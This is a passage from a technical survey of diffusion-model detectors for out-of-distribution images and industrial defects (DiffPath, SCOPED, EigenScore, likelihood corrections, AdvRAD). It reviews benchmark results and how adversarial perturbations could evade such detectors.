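| Normal images / outliers | Multiscale slopes | Curvature only, ImageNet model | Six numbers, ImageNet model | Six numbers, CelebA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.856 | 0.910 |
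| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.502 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10 / Textures | 0.986 | 0.685 | 0.841 | 0.923 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0.998 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.945 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.931 |

The SVHN failure does not appear in any column, in either direction. CIFAR-100 remains hard for every method, and the ImageNet model separates CIFAR-10 from CelebA no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502. Careless resizing would have hidden this second problem. Enlarging only the CIFAR-10 images raised the AUROC to 0.999, because the detector picked up the blur.

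The CelebA model's lead comes mostly from the six pairs that include CelebA, where it averages 0.979 and the ImageNet model averages 0.844. On the other six pairs, the CelebA model averages 0.883 and the ImageNet model 0.857. The claim that one model can serve every task therefore holds reasonably well, but it is safer to use a model trained on images similar to the normal data. Models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN averaged 0.853 and 0.838 over the twelve pairs, and an untrained network averaged 0.501.

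It is less clear that the shape of the path matters. The multiscale method follows no path and does slightly better overall. Following the path more accurately, with 50 steps instead of 10, lowered the six-number average from 0.931 to 0.910. Bomatter and colleagues' test showed that even the values at the end of the path can be informative. These results support taking several measurements and testing them in both directions more than they support measuring speed and bending in particular.

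The benchmark is also unreliable for comparing DiffPath with restoration. When Heng and colleagues re-ran Graham and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scored 0.390. Graham and colleagues had originally reported 0.979, and a score close to 0.390 when they used pixel error alone.

### What the divergence theorem proves

Heng and colleagues support their statistics with a theorem about the KL divergence between two image sources, P and Q. If each source follows its own probability flow ODE and both end in the same Gaussian noise, then

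KL(P‖Q) = ∫ c(t) · E_P‖ε_P(x_t, t) − ε_Q(x_t, t)‖² dt

where ε_P and ε_Q are the ideal noise predictors for the two sources and c(t) is a positive weight fixed by the noise schedule. Sources that differ must therefore have noise predictors that differ.

DiffPath computes a different quantity from the one in the theorem. It uses one network for both sources, so the difference inside the theorem would be zero at every point. Any difference in DiffPath's statistics has to come from the images passing through different points. The statistics also compare only the lengths of vectors, while the theorem compares the vectors themselves. Two vectors can have the same length and point in opposite directions, as with the negative images. The difference in length cannot exceed the distance between the vectors, so different average lengths would be a sign of divergence, but equal averages would not rule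 it out. The theorem also concerns averages over a source, while a detector has to judge one image.

Heng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires knowledge of both sources, which an unsupervised detector lacks. The link between the theorem and the detector is the observation that models trained on ImageNet or CelebA turn unfamiliar images into something close to Gaussian noise, though traces of the original sometimes remain. The case for DiffPath therefore depends on its experiments.

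In a less favourable replication, Shoushtari and colleagues ran the published code with a CelebA model and got 0.729 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN instead of 0.910, and 0.328 on SVHN against CelebA instead of 0.979. They used 500 images from each dataset, so the 0.729 has a standard error of about 0.016, which is too small for sampling noise to explain the gap. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) also say in *SCOPED* that DiffPath's settings were tuned on the OOD benchmarks.

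### Curvature and covariance since 2025

Several newer detectors borrow parts of DiffPath. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* uses a path-curvature score with a density fit on medical images. *DOSE3* (2025) uses the first three powers of the predicted noise to check recorded motion, but adds random noise to each sample instead of following the deterministic path.

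SCOPED replaces the path with a ratio at chosen noise levels. Let g(x) be the slope of the log-density and κ(x) its curvature, meaning minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p(x) over all pixels. For data drawn from p, the average of ‖g(x)‖² equals the average of κ(x), so

T(x) = ‖g(x)‖² / κ(x)

should be near 1 for a typical image. SCOPED estimates κ with random probe vectors, fits a density to the values of T for normal images at levels 1 and 300, and uses whichever level gives the more abnormal result. This takes two network calls and two derivative computations of similar cost. On nine dataset pairs, with the same CelebA model as DiffPath, it averaged 0.892, against 0.918 for DiffPath.

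Barkley and colleagues chose the levels using only normal images and regard the method as robust to the choice. The average AUROC is robust, but the results for some pairs are not. Replacing level 300 with level 200 raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.814 to 0.904 but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.940 to 0.285. The method also multiplies T by +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the summed slope. Without that factor, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.468 to 0.863, while CelebA against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.924 to 0.602.

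EigenScore, by Shoushtari and colleagues, measures how uncertain the denoiser is. Many clean images could have produced a given noised one, and the posterior covariance describes their spread. This covariance equals the noise variance times the derivative matrix of the denoiser, so EigenScore can estimate its largest eigenvalues by nudging the noised image in a few directions and measuring how far the denoiser's output moves. At each of several noise levels, it sums the three largest eigenvalues and converts the total to a Z-score. The OOD score is the sum of these Z-scores.

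Shoushtari and colleagues argue that EigenScore fixes a weakness of DiffPath, whose statistics can be either higher or lower for outliers. They claim that denoising error is always larger on average for outliers than for normal images. Their proof shows only that a denoiser trained on normal images does worse on outliers than a denoiser trained on those outliers would. It does not compare outliers with normal images, and in the Gaussian-pixel example the flat outlier has the lower error. The best denoiser in that example is linear, so the covariance is the same for every image and EigenScore would do no better than chance.

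On real images it does much better than that. The table compares the newer methods. The "tuned" column uses noise levels chosen for each dataset pair on a validation set that includes outliers, which an unsupervised detector would not have. The "fixed" column uses the same five levels throughout.

| Normal images / outliers | DiffPath, re-run by Shoushtari and colleagues | SCOPED | EigenScore, tuned | EigenScore, fixed |
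|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.729 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.885 | 0.940 | 0.885 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.554 | 0.477 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.328 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.896 | 0.893 |

The CIFAR-100 result is remarkable because it holds under the fixed settings, requires no pretrained encoder, and is far above anything the likelihood or restoration methods achieved on that pair. However, the fixed version scored only 0.635 when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the outliers. An independent replication would be useful.

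### What an attacker would face

The papers on multiscale slopes, DiffPath, SCOPED and EigenScore report no adversarial attacks, and no attack on a path statistic seems to have been published. Any claim about how well these detectors would resist attack therefore rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

DiffPath looks easy to differentiate. Its path is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same score, and an attacker can compute an exact gradient by working backwards through only ten network calls. The weights may be public, since Heng and colleagues took their ImageNet model from a public repository. Only the density fitted to the normal images would then be private, and an attacker with similar images could approximate it.

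The two-sided test requires a different objective, because pushing a statistic as far as possible in one direction would move an outlier through the normal range and out the other side. The attacker can instead minimise (S(x) − S*)², where S* is a typical normal value of the statistic S, and stop once S(x) is inside the range. This is a small change to PGD. It also avoids maximising the fitted density, which is nearly flat far from the normal values and so gives only a small gradient there. Causing false alarms is simpler, because a normal image can leave the range in either direction.

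Six summary numbers only weakly constrain an image with 3,072 values. To first order, hitting six targets means solving six linear equations in 3,072 unknowns, which has a solution whenever the six gradients are independent. The solution must also fit within the attack budget. For one statistic, the smallest l2 change is the gap to the target divided by the gradient's length, and the smallest l-infinity change is the gap divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose the gap is 20 and the gradient has length 50, spread evenly over all 3,072 values. The l2 change is then 0.4, and the l-infinity change is 0.0072, just under 2/255. Nobody seems to have published these gradients for DiffPath, although they would be easy to measure.

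The Gaussian-pixel example suggests that a small perturbation budget might not be enough. Its flat outlier has a pixel standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.3 for a textured normal image, so matching the normal image's speed would take changes of about 64/255 per pixel. Real networks are probably far more sensitive. Faint random noise reversed Glow's ranking, and a perturbation computed from the gradient should do more than random noise of the same size. But the noise result concerns Glow's likelihood and may not carry over to path statistics.

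SCOPED poses a different difficulty. Its curvature term already contains derivatives of the network, so computing an exact gradient requires differentiating them again. *TriScore* (2026) deals with a similar term in a detector built on an image classifier, where part of the detector divides by a squared gradient length. The paper's adaptive attack recomputes that denominator at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, which is a form of BPDA. An attacker could treat SCOPED's κ(x) the same way and change only the slope in the numerator. EigenScore needs no such substitute because it estimates its eigenvalues from differences between ordinary network outputs. Its score is one-sided, so an attacker hiding an outlier only has to lower the eigenvalues.

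## Can an attacker raise the likelihood of an image?

To hide an outlier from a likelihood detector, an attacker has to raise the image's likelihood. Heng and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 already tend to score house numbers as more likely than photographs, so an attacker doesn't have to alter those images. The attack matters for outliers that start with a low likelihood, and for detectors that correct the likelihood so that house numbers no longer pass.

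### Earlier attacks on Glow

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, used PGD to try both raising and lowering the likelihood that Glow assigns to images. Lowering it was very easy. Clean CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.4 bits per dimension, where a higher number means less likely. An l-infinity budget of 2/255 raised the average to 14, and 4/255 raised it to 320. Random noise lowers the likelihood much less. On RealNVP, a related model trained on faces, a budget of 8/255 raised the average from 2.9 to 24.9 with PGD, but only to 5.8 with random noise.

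Pope and colleagues tried to raise the likelihood of images of random noise. With a budget of 8/255, one such image reached 4.2 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 model, which they describe as on a par with normal images. That is still 0.8 bits per dimension above the CIFAR-10 average, or about 2,500 bits over the whole image, although individual photographs vary a lot (one of a frog scored 1.6).

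Training Glow on an equal mix of clean and attacked images helped against the attack that lowers likelihood. The average at 2/255 was 5.0 instead of 14, and the average for clean images worsened only slightly, to 3.6.

### A likelihood with a usable gradient

A diffusion model's likelihood is harder to attack because computing it means solving an equation. Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, did this at Intel Labs with a published CIFAR-10 model. If the ODE carries an image x_0 at time 0 to a noise image x_1 at time 1, and F(x_t, t) is the rate at which the image moves, then

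log p(x_0) = log p_1(x_1) + ∫ div F(x_t, t) dt

The first term on the right is the Gaussian density at the noise end, and the integral accounts for the change of volume along the path. The divergence, div F, is the sum over all pixels of how fast each pixel's rate of change grows with that pixel's own value.

Computing the divergence exactly takes about as many derivative computations as the image has values, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The usual shortcut draws a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1. With J for the matrix of derivatives of F,

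zᵀJz = Σ_i J_ii + Σ_(i≠j) z_i z_j J_ij

The first sum is the divergence, and the second averages to zero over random draws of z. One draw therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

For the attack, Arvinte and colleagues froze z and solved the ODE in 21 steps with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which calls the network four times per step. This made the likelihood a deterministic function of the pixels, so they could compute its exact gradient by backpropagating through the whole solver. Each gradient step took 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory, so a full run of 500 steps took nearly five hours.

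They measured the results by running the same solver with 1,001 much smaller steps and drawing a new z at each one. An attack that worked only because of the coarse steps or the frozen z would fail this check.

### Six ways to search for likely images

All six attacks search for a perturbation that maximizes the likelihood, but they differ in where they start and what they may change. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.06 is about 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, and 0.16 is about 20/255.

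The near-sample attack starts from a CIFAR-10 test photograph and may change each value by up to 0.06. The high-complexity attack has the same start and budget, but also rewards fine detail. It maximises

log p(x + δ) + λ · (energy of the image's finest waves)

The waves come from the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves. Their energy is a proxy for the image's PNG file size, which has no useful gradient.

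Two attacks start from Gaussian noise and have a budget of 0.16. The random-region attack maximises the full likelihood, while the prior-only attack maximises only the density at the noise end, leaving out the integral. The unrestricted attack starts from a uniform grey image and can reach any valid image.

Reverse integration starts from the noise image that corresponds to a photograph, changes each of its values by up to 0.16, and runs the ODE backwards to produce a picture. This limit applies to the noise image, so the picture itself can change by any amount.

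Arvinte and colleagues ran the attacks on 20 samples. The table gives figures for one illustrated image per attack. Log-likelihoods are in nats per value, and higher means more likely. Compressed size is in PNG bytes per value.

| Image | Log-likelihood, 21 steps | Log-likelihood, 1,001 steps | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | 2.38 | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.783 |
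| High-complexity (λ = 1) | 2.41 | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Reverse integration | 4.67 | 6.69 | 0.400 |
| Unrestricted | 4.88 | 3.72 | 0.603 |
| Random region | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior-only | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.858 |

The near-sample attack raised the log-likelihood by 1.16 nats per value, or about 3,600 nats for the whole image. The photograph became visibly smoother and compressed slightly better. Reverse integration raised the likelihood much more and produced very smooth, nearly single-coloured pictures. In one case it turned a vehicle into the silhouette of a cat, which Arvinte and colleagues take as a sign that the model has learned something meaningful. Reverse integration is less useful for hiding an outlier, because the attacker needs the picture to keep its original content. Only the near-sample and high-complexity attacks stay close to a given picture.

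### Why higher likelihood means a smoother image

A Gaussian model shows why an attacker limited to small changes removes detail. Suppose the training images vary with standard deviation τ in some direction, and an image lies a distance c from the average in that direction. This deviation lowers the image's log-density by c²/(2τ²). For a typical image, removing the deviation gains half a nat on average, whatever τ is, but requires a change of about τ in length. The attacker therefore gains most for a given size of change in the directions where images vary least. In photographs these are mostly fine details, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

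Pope and colleagues prove a related result about lowering the likelihood. For a Gaussian model and an image exactly at the mean, the perturbation that lowers the likelihood most points in the direction of least variance.

Under the Gaussian model, a typical image could gain only half a nat per value in total, because removing every deviation would bring it to the peak of the density. The near-sample image gained more than twice that, and the reverse-integration image gained 4.36 nats per value. The one photograph tested might be unusual, but gains this large suggest that the diffusion model's density rises far more sharply towards simple images than a Gaussian's would. This fits the account by Kamkari and colleagues, in which simple images occupy thin regions of very high density.

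### Transfer from the fast solver to the accurate one

The near-sample image's log-likelihood rose by 1.39 nats per value under the fast solver. Under the accurate solver it rose by 1.16, or 83% as much, even though that solver used new random vectors. The attacker can therefore use a fast approximation of the detector's likelihood.

The approximation is less reliable for the other attacks. Its estimate was 1.16 nats too high for the unrestricted image and 2.02 nats too low for the reverse-integration image. For the high-complexity image, it gave a gain of 0.03, while the accurate solver gave a loss of 0.15.

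In a test with the prior-only attack, the simpler Euler method, with smaller steps and the same running time, overestimated the likelihood by twice as much as the Runge–Kutta method. Arvinte and colleagues also chose a diffusion model variant for which the fast estimate was more accurate than for the common alternative, so transfer could be worse on other models.

### No image with both high likelihood and high complexity

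None of the attacks found an image that was both very likely and hard to compress. In the high-complexity attack on a single photograph, raising λ from 0.1 to 3 increased the compressed size from 0.794 to 0.857 and lowered the log-likelihood from 3.10 to 1.96.

Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the estimate is "robust against high-likelihood, high-complexity attacks", but their attacks may have been too weak to support this. The random-region attack was unstable and sometimes diverged, which they interpret as a sign of gradient masking, where the gradient is a poor guide to better images nearby. The prior-only attack converged more smoothly and reached a higher likelihood in their convergence test, even though it optimised only part of the objective. Reverse integration and the unrestricted attack had not fully converged by the end of the run.

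As a check, Arvinte and colleagues scored some single-colour images without any optimisation, and the best one had a log-likelihood of 7.55. The unrestricted attack could have produced that image, but the example shown in the paper reached only 3.72. Since the attack failed to find a simple image with a much higher likelihood, it could also have failed to find complex ones.

### Does subtracting the compressed size make the score safe?

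From the trade-off, Arvinte and colleagues infer that a likelihood corrected for complexity could be used safely for robust OOD detection. They did not test such a detector. The correction they have in mind comes from Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, who define the OOD score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

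with both terms in bits per value, where L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression. A compressor can be read as a second model, one meant for images in general, which gives an image the probability 2^(−size). A normal image should fit the trained model much better than this general one, so its S should be low. A smooth outlier fits both models well, so its high likelihood no longer makes it look normal.

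The correction works on clean images. Serrà and colleagues found that Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the corrected score S had 0.950 with the compressor FLIF, 0.974 with JPEG 2000 and 0.787 with PNG. Compressed size alone gave 0.077, almost the same as the likelihood, so the likelihood mostly measured complexity on this pair.

The published figures allow a rough test of the corrected score under attack. Dividing the log-likelihood in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits, and multiplying the compressed size in bytes by 8 does the same. Their sum is −S, apart from a constant that depends on the pixel scale, so a higher sum means the image is more normal by the corrected score.

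| Image | Log-likelihood in bits | 8 × compressed size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | 3.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Near-sample | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| High-complexity (λ = 1) | 3.1 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Reverse integration | 9.7 | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| Unrestricted | 5.4 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Random region | 1.8 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Prior-only | 1.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |

Both attacks that started from the photograph moved the corrected score towards normal, as did reverse integration. The near-sample image gained 1.7 bits of likelihood per value but lost only 0.15 bits of compressed size, so subtracting the size cancels less than a tenth of the gain. A trade-off between likelihood and complexity protects the corrected score only if the compressed size falls by at least one bit for each bit of likelihood gained.

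Arvinte and colleagues speak of scaling the complexity before subtracting it, so a different weight might seem to help. Let the detector use

log₂ p(x) + a · (8 × compressed size)

with some positive weight a. The near-sample image has a higher value than the photograph unless a exceeds about 11. The high-complexity image has a higher value whenever a exceeds about 0.37. No positive weight stops both, and between those limits both succeed. A weight of 11 would also make the score depend mainly on compressed size, so adding noise would make almost any image look normal.

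The high-complexity attack is already an attack on the corrected score, because it rewards likelihood and fine detail, which both make that score rate an image as more normal. On the illustrated image, it failed when judged by likelihood alone but succeeded when judged by the sum. Its reward for fine waves has a gradient and replaces the compressor, as a substitute function does in BPDA. An attacker could probably do better by tuning λ to maximise the sum and checking the result with the detector's own compressor.

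Some images pass without any optimisation. Arvinte and colleagues made seven images by adding blurred noise of different strengths to a black image. The same arithmetic gives these images sums between 10.9 and 11.4, above the photograph's 9.8. The correction does better on seven single-colour images, six of which have sums below the photograph's, and on seven images of plain noise, whose sums lie between 6.6 and 7.6.

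### Limits of the test

The comparison uses one photograph and one attacked image per method. Corrected scores also vary among normal photographs, and we can't convert a rise of 1.5 bits into a robust AUROC without knowing how much they vary. The calculation does show that the trade-off does not guarantee a safe detector, because the trade-off holds for these images and the corrected score still moves the wrong way.

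More seriously, no attack started from a real outlier such as an SVHN digit. The near-sample attack made photographs look even more normal, which an attacker has little reason to do. SVHN digits are already smooth, so there is less detail to remove and the gain could be smaller, but the attacker only has to close the gap between the digit's score and that of an ordinary photograph. Running the high-complexity attack on SVHN images and reporting the corrected score before and after would show whether the attack works on real outliers, and would need little new code.

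Rounding may also reduce the largest gains. An image file stores each value as one of 256 brightness levels, which are about 1/128 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. If the density were constant across one step in every value, a log-density above 7 bits per value would give the stored image a probability greater than one. The reverse-integration image has a log-density of 9.7 bits per value, so the density around it must drop steeply within one brightness step, and rounding could lower the image's likelihood. The near-sample image is below this limit, at 5.0 bits per value.

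### Other corrections under attack

A two-sided typicality test, like the one in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, would flag an image whose likelihood had been pushed too high. As with the path statistics, an attacker can evade the test by aiming for a typical likelihood. An image of a house number usually has too high a likelihood, and the attacker may not need a gradient to lower it. Faint random noise was enough to reverse Glow's ranking, so a smaller amount should bring the likelihood close to the average.

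The test originally averaged the likelihoods of a batch of images before the comparison. The cascaded model's evaluation used single images, which is harder for the detector. Batches would help if every image came from the same attacker, but one outlier among normal images would barely change the average.

Goodier and Campbell's ratio across noise levels takes its correction from the diffusion model itself. The whole ratio is therefore differentiable, so an attacker would not need a differentiable substitute for a compressor.

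### High-likelihood images without a detector attack

Later work on image generation found similar kinds of image. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) looks for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood. Its method starts with a noisy image and runs the usual random denoising process without the randomness. For Gaussian data, this finds the most likely clean image given the noisy one. For real images it is only an approximation, but on CIFAR-10, at every noise level tested, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the image it found.

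With larger models, low starting noise gave blurry pictures, moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, and high noise gave blank images. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. An attacker can therefore raise the likelihood with ordinary photo-editing software and no access to the model. Karczewski and colleagues also cite Ben-Hamu and colleagues, who found that pasting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood under a flow-based model.

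They report a correlation of 0.97 between likelihood and how small the PNG file is. They measured it on 1,344 images, with 192 at each of seven blur strengths, one of which was no blur. Six in seven were therefore blurred copies, and the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs. Even a correlation this high would not protect a corrected score, because it does not determine how many bits of likelihood an image gains for each bit saved by compression.

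Karczewski and colleagues also compared likelihood estimates on 512 generated images and found that the ELBO and the ODE likelihood correlated strongly. An attacker might therefore save compute by taking gradients of the ELBO and using the ODE likelihood only to check the result. Estimating the ELBO with one noise draw takes one network call, while the 21-step ODE solver takes 84. However, the correlation might not hold for images optimised this way, because optimisation could push them to where the two estimates disagree.

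One-sided likelihood thresholds are still in use. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects an intrusion detection system for energy networks against attackers who try to copy it by sending made-up queries and learning from the answers. It computes each query's likelihood with flow matching and flags those below the range of legitimate queries. *FlowGuard* calibrates the direction of the threshold on the data at hand, which deals with reversals like the SVHN failure but not with an attacker who adapts. Someone making up queries doesn't have to stay close to an original image, so they could keep only the queries that a similar model rates as likely, provided those still reveal enough about the system to copy it.

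## Can an attacker make an anomaly restore well?

An attacker who wants to hide an outlier from a restoration detector needs a small perturbation that makes the diffusion model restore the outlier well. Cao and colleagues attacked their own restoration detector, AdvRAD, and found it fairly robust on photographs of defective industrial parts.

### Erasing the defect and the attack together

The idea grew out of DiffPure, a defence for image classifiers that Nie and colleagues published in 2022. DiffPure adds noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier. This tends to remove an attacker's perturbation along with the noise. In a photograph of a defective part, it tends to remove the defect too, so a detector that sees only the cleaned image has no defect to find.

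AdvRAD avoids this problem by comparing the restoration with the input image. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of scratched leather. If the model removes both the scratch and the perturbation, the restoration shows clean leather while the input still shows a scratch. The error is large, so the detector flags the image without the model having to distinguish a defect from an attack.

The argument is weaker for normal images, because a perturbation that the model removes adds to the error, but the perturbation budget limits this effect. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 2/255 contributes a squared error of about 0.00006, while a scratch that differs from its surroundings by 0.2 contributes 0.04, more than 600 times as much.

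To do real damage, the attacker has to change what the network restores. Hiding the scratch means getting the network to put it back, which by the one-step identity means getting it to predict the added noise accurately in that part of the image. The Gaussian-pixel example suggests that this is hard for a well-behaved denoiser. The best one-step restoration there multiplies the noised pixel by c = s²/(s² + n²), so a perturbation δ changes the error

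(x + δ) − c · (x + δ + n · ε)

by (1 − c) · δ, which is always smaller than δ. Any larger effect has to come from a network that responds to small patterns more strongly than this linear denoiser does.

Cao and colleagues add enough noise to dominate both the defect and the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. At their noise level of 100 out of 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 42 brightness steps out of 255, if the model uses the usual pixel values from −1 to 1. The perturbation changes each pixel by at most 2 steps.

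That comparison overstates the protection the noise gives. The perturbation can change all 196,608 values of an image in a coordinated way, which gives it a total length of about 887 steps. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 42. So although the noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, the whole pattern is still about 21 standard deviations strong. A network could respond to it, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

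### From the restored image to a score

AdvRAD restores the image with a single network call. On a sample of three categories, this detected defects at least as well as restoring in many steps. For screws, the AUROC was 0.993 with one call and 0.964 with a hundred. On an old graphics card, the single call also took half a second per image instead of 46 seconds. It makes attacks easier too, since the gradient passes through the network only once, so AdvRAD's robustness can't come from a long chain of calls that weakens the gradient.

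The score comes from an error map, which Cao and colleagues compute in four steps:

1. Shrink the input and the restoration to full, half, quarter and eighth size, and take the squared difference at each size, averaged over the colour channels.
2. Enlarge the four maps to full size, average them, and smooth the result.
3. Subtract the average map for normal training images.
4. Take the largest absolute value anywhere in the map.

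Shrinking the images suppresses errors that vary randomly from pixel to pixel. If the images are shrunk to an eighth of their width and height, with each new pixel averaging 64 original ones, the standard deviation of independent errors falls from 0.03 to about 0.004, while a dent that covers all 64 pixels keeps its full error. A fine perturbation that alternates between lighter and darker also averages out.

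Because the detector takes the largest error as the image's score, an attacker can cause a false alarm by creating a large error in only one place, but to hide a defect they must reduce the error everywhere it is visible. The robust AUROC combines both attacks, so we can't tell from a low robust AUROC whether defects now restore well or normal parts restore badly.

### Results under PGD

On the 15 categories of MVTec AD, AdvRAD had an average AUROC of 0.939 on clean images and 0.811 under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 2/255. The same attack reduced the AUROCs of five other detectors to between 0 and 0.023, including CFA, which had scored 0.992 on clean images.

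| MVTec AD category | Clean | l2 attack, ρ = 0.2 | l-infinity attack, ρ = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Toothbrush | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.958 |
| Wood | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Carpet | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.705 |
| Capsule | 0.905 | 0.681 | 0.535 |
| Pill | 0.944 | 0.803 | 0.390 |
| Cable | 0.792 | 0.657 | 0.389 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.811 |

Detection failed in two categories, which the average does not show. Attacked normal cables and pills usually scored higher than attacked defective ones. Cable was already a fairly weak category before the attack, but Pill fell from 0.944, so good detection on clean images does not guarantee robustness.

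The results were similar on two other datasets. On ViSA, which has twelve kinds of object, including circuit boards, candles and cashews, the average fell from 0.963 to 0.813, while every rival fell to 0.007 or less. On BTAD, which has three industrial products, the average fell from 0.932 to 0.878, while the best rival fell to 0.152.

Most of these competing detectors had no defence. Three autoencoder-based detectors designed to resist attacks or contaminated data scored between 0.160 and 0.299 on MVTec AD under the l-infinity attack, but they are weak baselines because they scored only 0.464 to 0.647 on clean images. Two of the three did better than AdvRAD on Cable, at 0.443 and 0.422. CFA scored 0.264 on BTAD after adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Such a detector has only normal images to train on, so its training never includes attacked images of defects.

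### Purifying the image before a separate detector

To test the approach they argue against, Cao and colleagues also ran DiffPure before CFA. The table gives the averages on MVTec AD for different noise levels.

| Noise level of the purifier | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.896 | 0.424 |
| 50 | 0.853 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| 200 | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.496 |

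With little noise, both the defect and the attack survive. With more noise, the purifier repairs the defects, so clean detection gets steadily worse. The robust AUROC peaks at 0.532, barely above chance. Choosing the best noise level for each category after seeing the results would raise the average only to 0.592. On ViSA, the highest average was 0.400.

This supports the explanation that comparing the restoration with the input is essential. At level 100, DiffPure and AdvRAD add noise to the same degree, and both use a diffusion model to remove it. The main difference is that AdvRAD uses what the model removed as evidence, while CFA never sees it. (They also restore with different numbers of steps, and CFA relies on a pretrained classification network.)

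Purification did better in a few cases. At its best level it scored 0.634 on Cable and 0.444 on Pill, the two categories where AdvRAD failed. This is possibly because normal images in these categories are hard to restore accurately, which would harm a detector that measures restoration error more than one that looks for unfamiliar features.

### AnoDDPM as a control

AdvRAD's robustness might come only from its random noise, which can keep PGD from finding a harmful perturbation even when one exists. AnoDDPM, which adds cloud-like simplex noise instead of Gaussian noise, is a useful comparison. Cao and colleagues tested it twice with one-step restoration, scoring images once by the largest squared pixel error and once with AdvRAD's error map. Each table entry gives the clean AUROC, then the AUROC under the l-infinity attack.

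| Category | AnoDDPM, largest pixel error | AnoDDPM, AdvRAD's error map | AdvRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.999 / 0.816 | 1.000 / 0.414 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| Toothbrush | 0.994 / 0.147 | 1.000 / 0.169 | 1.000 / 0.958 |
| Zipper | 0.919 / 0.722 | 0.989 / 0.641 | 0.997 / 0.962 |
| Pill | 0.607 / 0.498 | 0.710 / 0.317 | 0.944 / 0.390 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.832 / 0.353 | 0.840 / 0.231 | 0.939 / 0.811 |

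Randomness alone doesn't make a detector robust. AnoDDPM was random and used one step, yet plain PGD reduced its average AUROC to 0.353 without averaging over noise draws. The error map doesn't explain the gap between the two detectors either, because adding it to AnoDDPM lowered the robust AUROC to 0.231. AnoDDPM's weaker clean performance also doesn't fully explain the gap. With the same error map, both detectors were perfect on clean toothbrushes, but under attack AnoDDPM fell to 0.169 and the other detector only to 0.958.

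Cao and colleagues blame the simplex noise, which they say suits industrial images poorly and makes the model less robust. A plausible reason is that simplex noise is smooth, so it covers coarse patterns well but leaves fine ones nearly untouched, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong in both. An attacker can put the perturbation in the fine patterns, where it reaches the network almost undisturbed and may cause a strong reaction.

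Two of their other experiments fit this explanation, since they suggest that stronger Gaussian noise gives more protection. In the first, on four categories (bottles, grids, toothbrushes and wood), the robust AUROC was 0.917 at noise level 50, 0.969 at level 100 and 0.974 at level 200. (The paper gives the level-100 average as 0.947, but the four category results it reports average 0.969.) In the second, on a slightly different set of four categories, switching from a linear to a cosine noise schedule lowered the robust AUROC from 0.921 to 0.884 and hardly changed the clean AUROC. If the noise level stayed at 100, the cosine schedule would have added only about half as much noise.

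Still, the comparison does not isolate the type of noise. A network trained on simplex noise learns a different denoising task, so the difference in results could come from training instead of from the noise used at test time. A better control would hold the architecture, training budget and total noise strength fixed and vary only how smooth the noise is.

The AnoDDPM control shows that not every kind of random noise stops PGD, but Gaussian noise may still have weakened the attack on AdvRAD. If simplex noise hardly disturbs fine patterns, the gradient for those patterns may be similar from draw to draw, which would make AnoDDPM easier to attack with plain PGD. Gaussian noise could make the gradient vary much more between draws.

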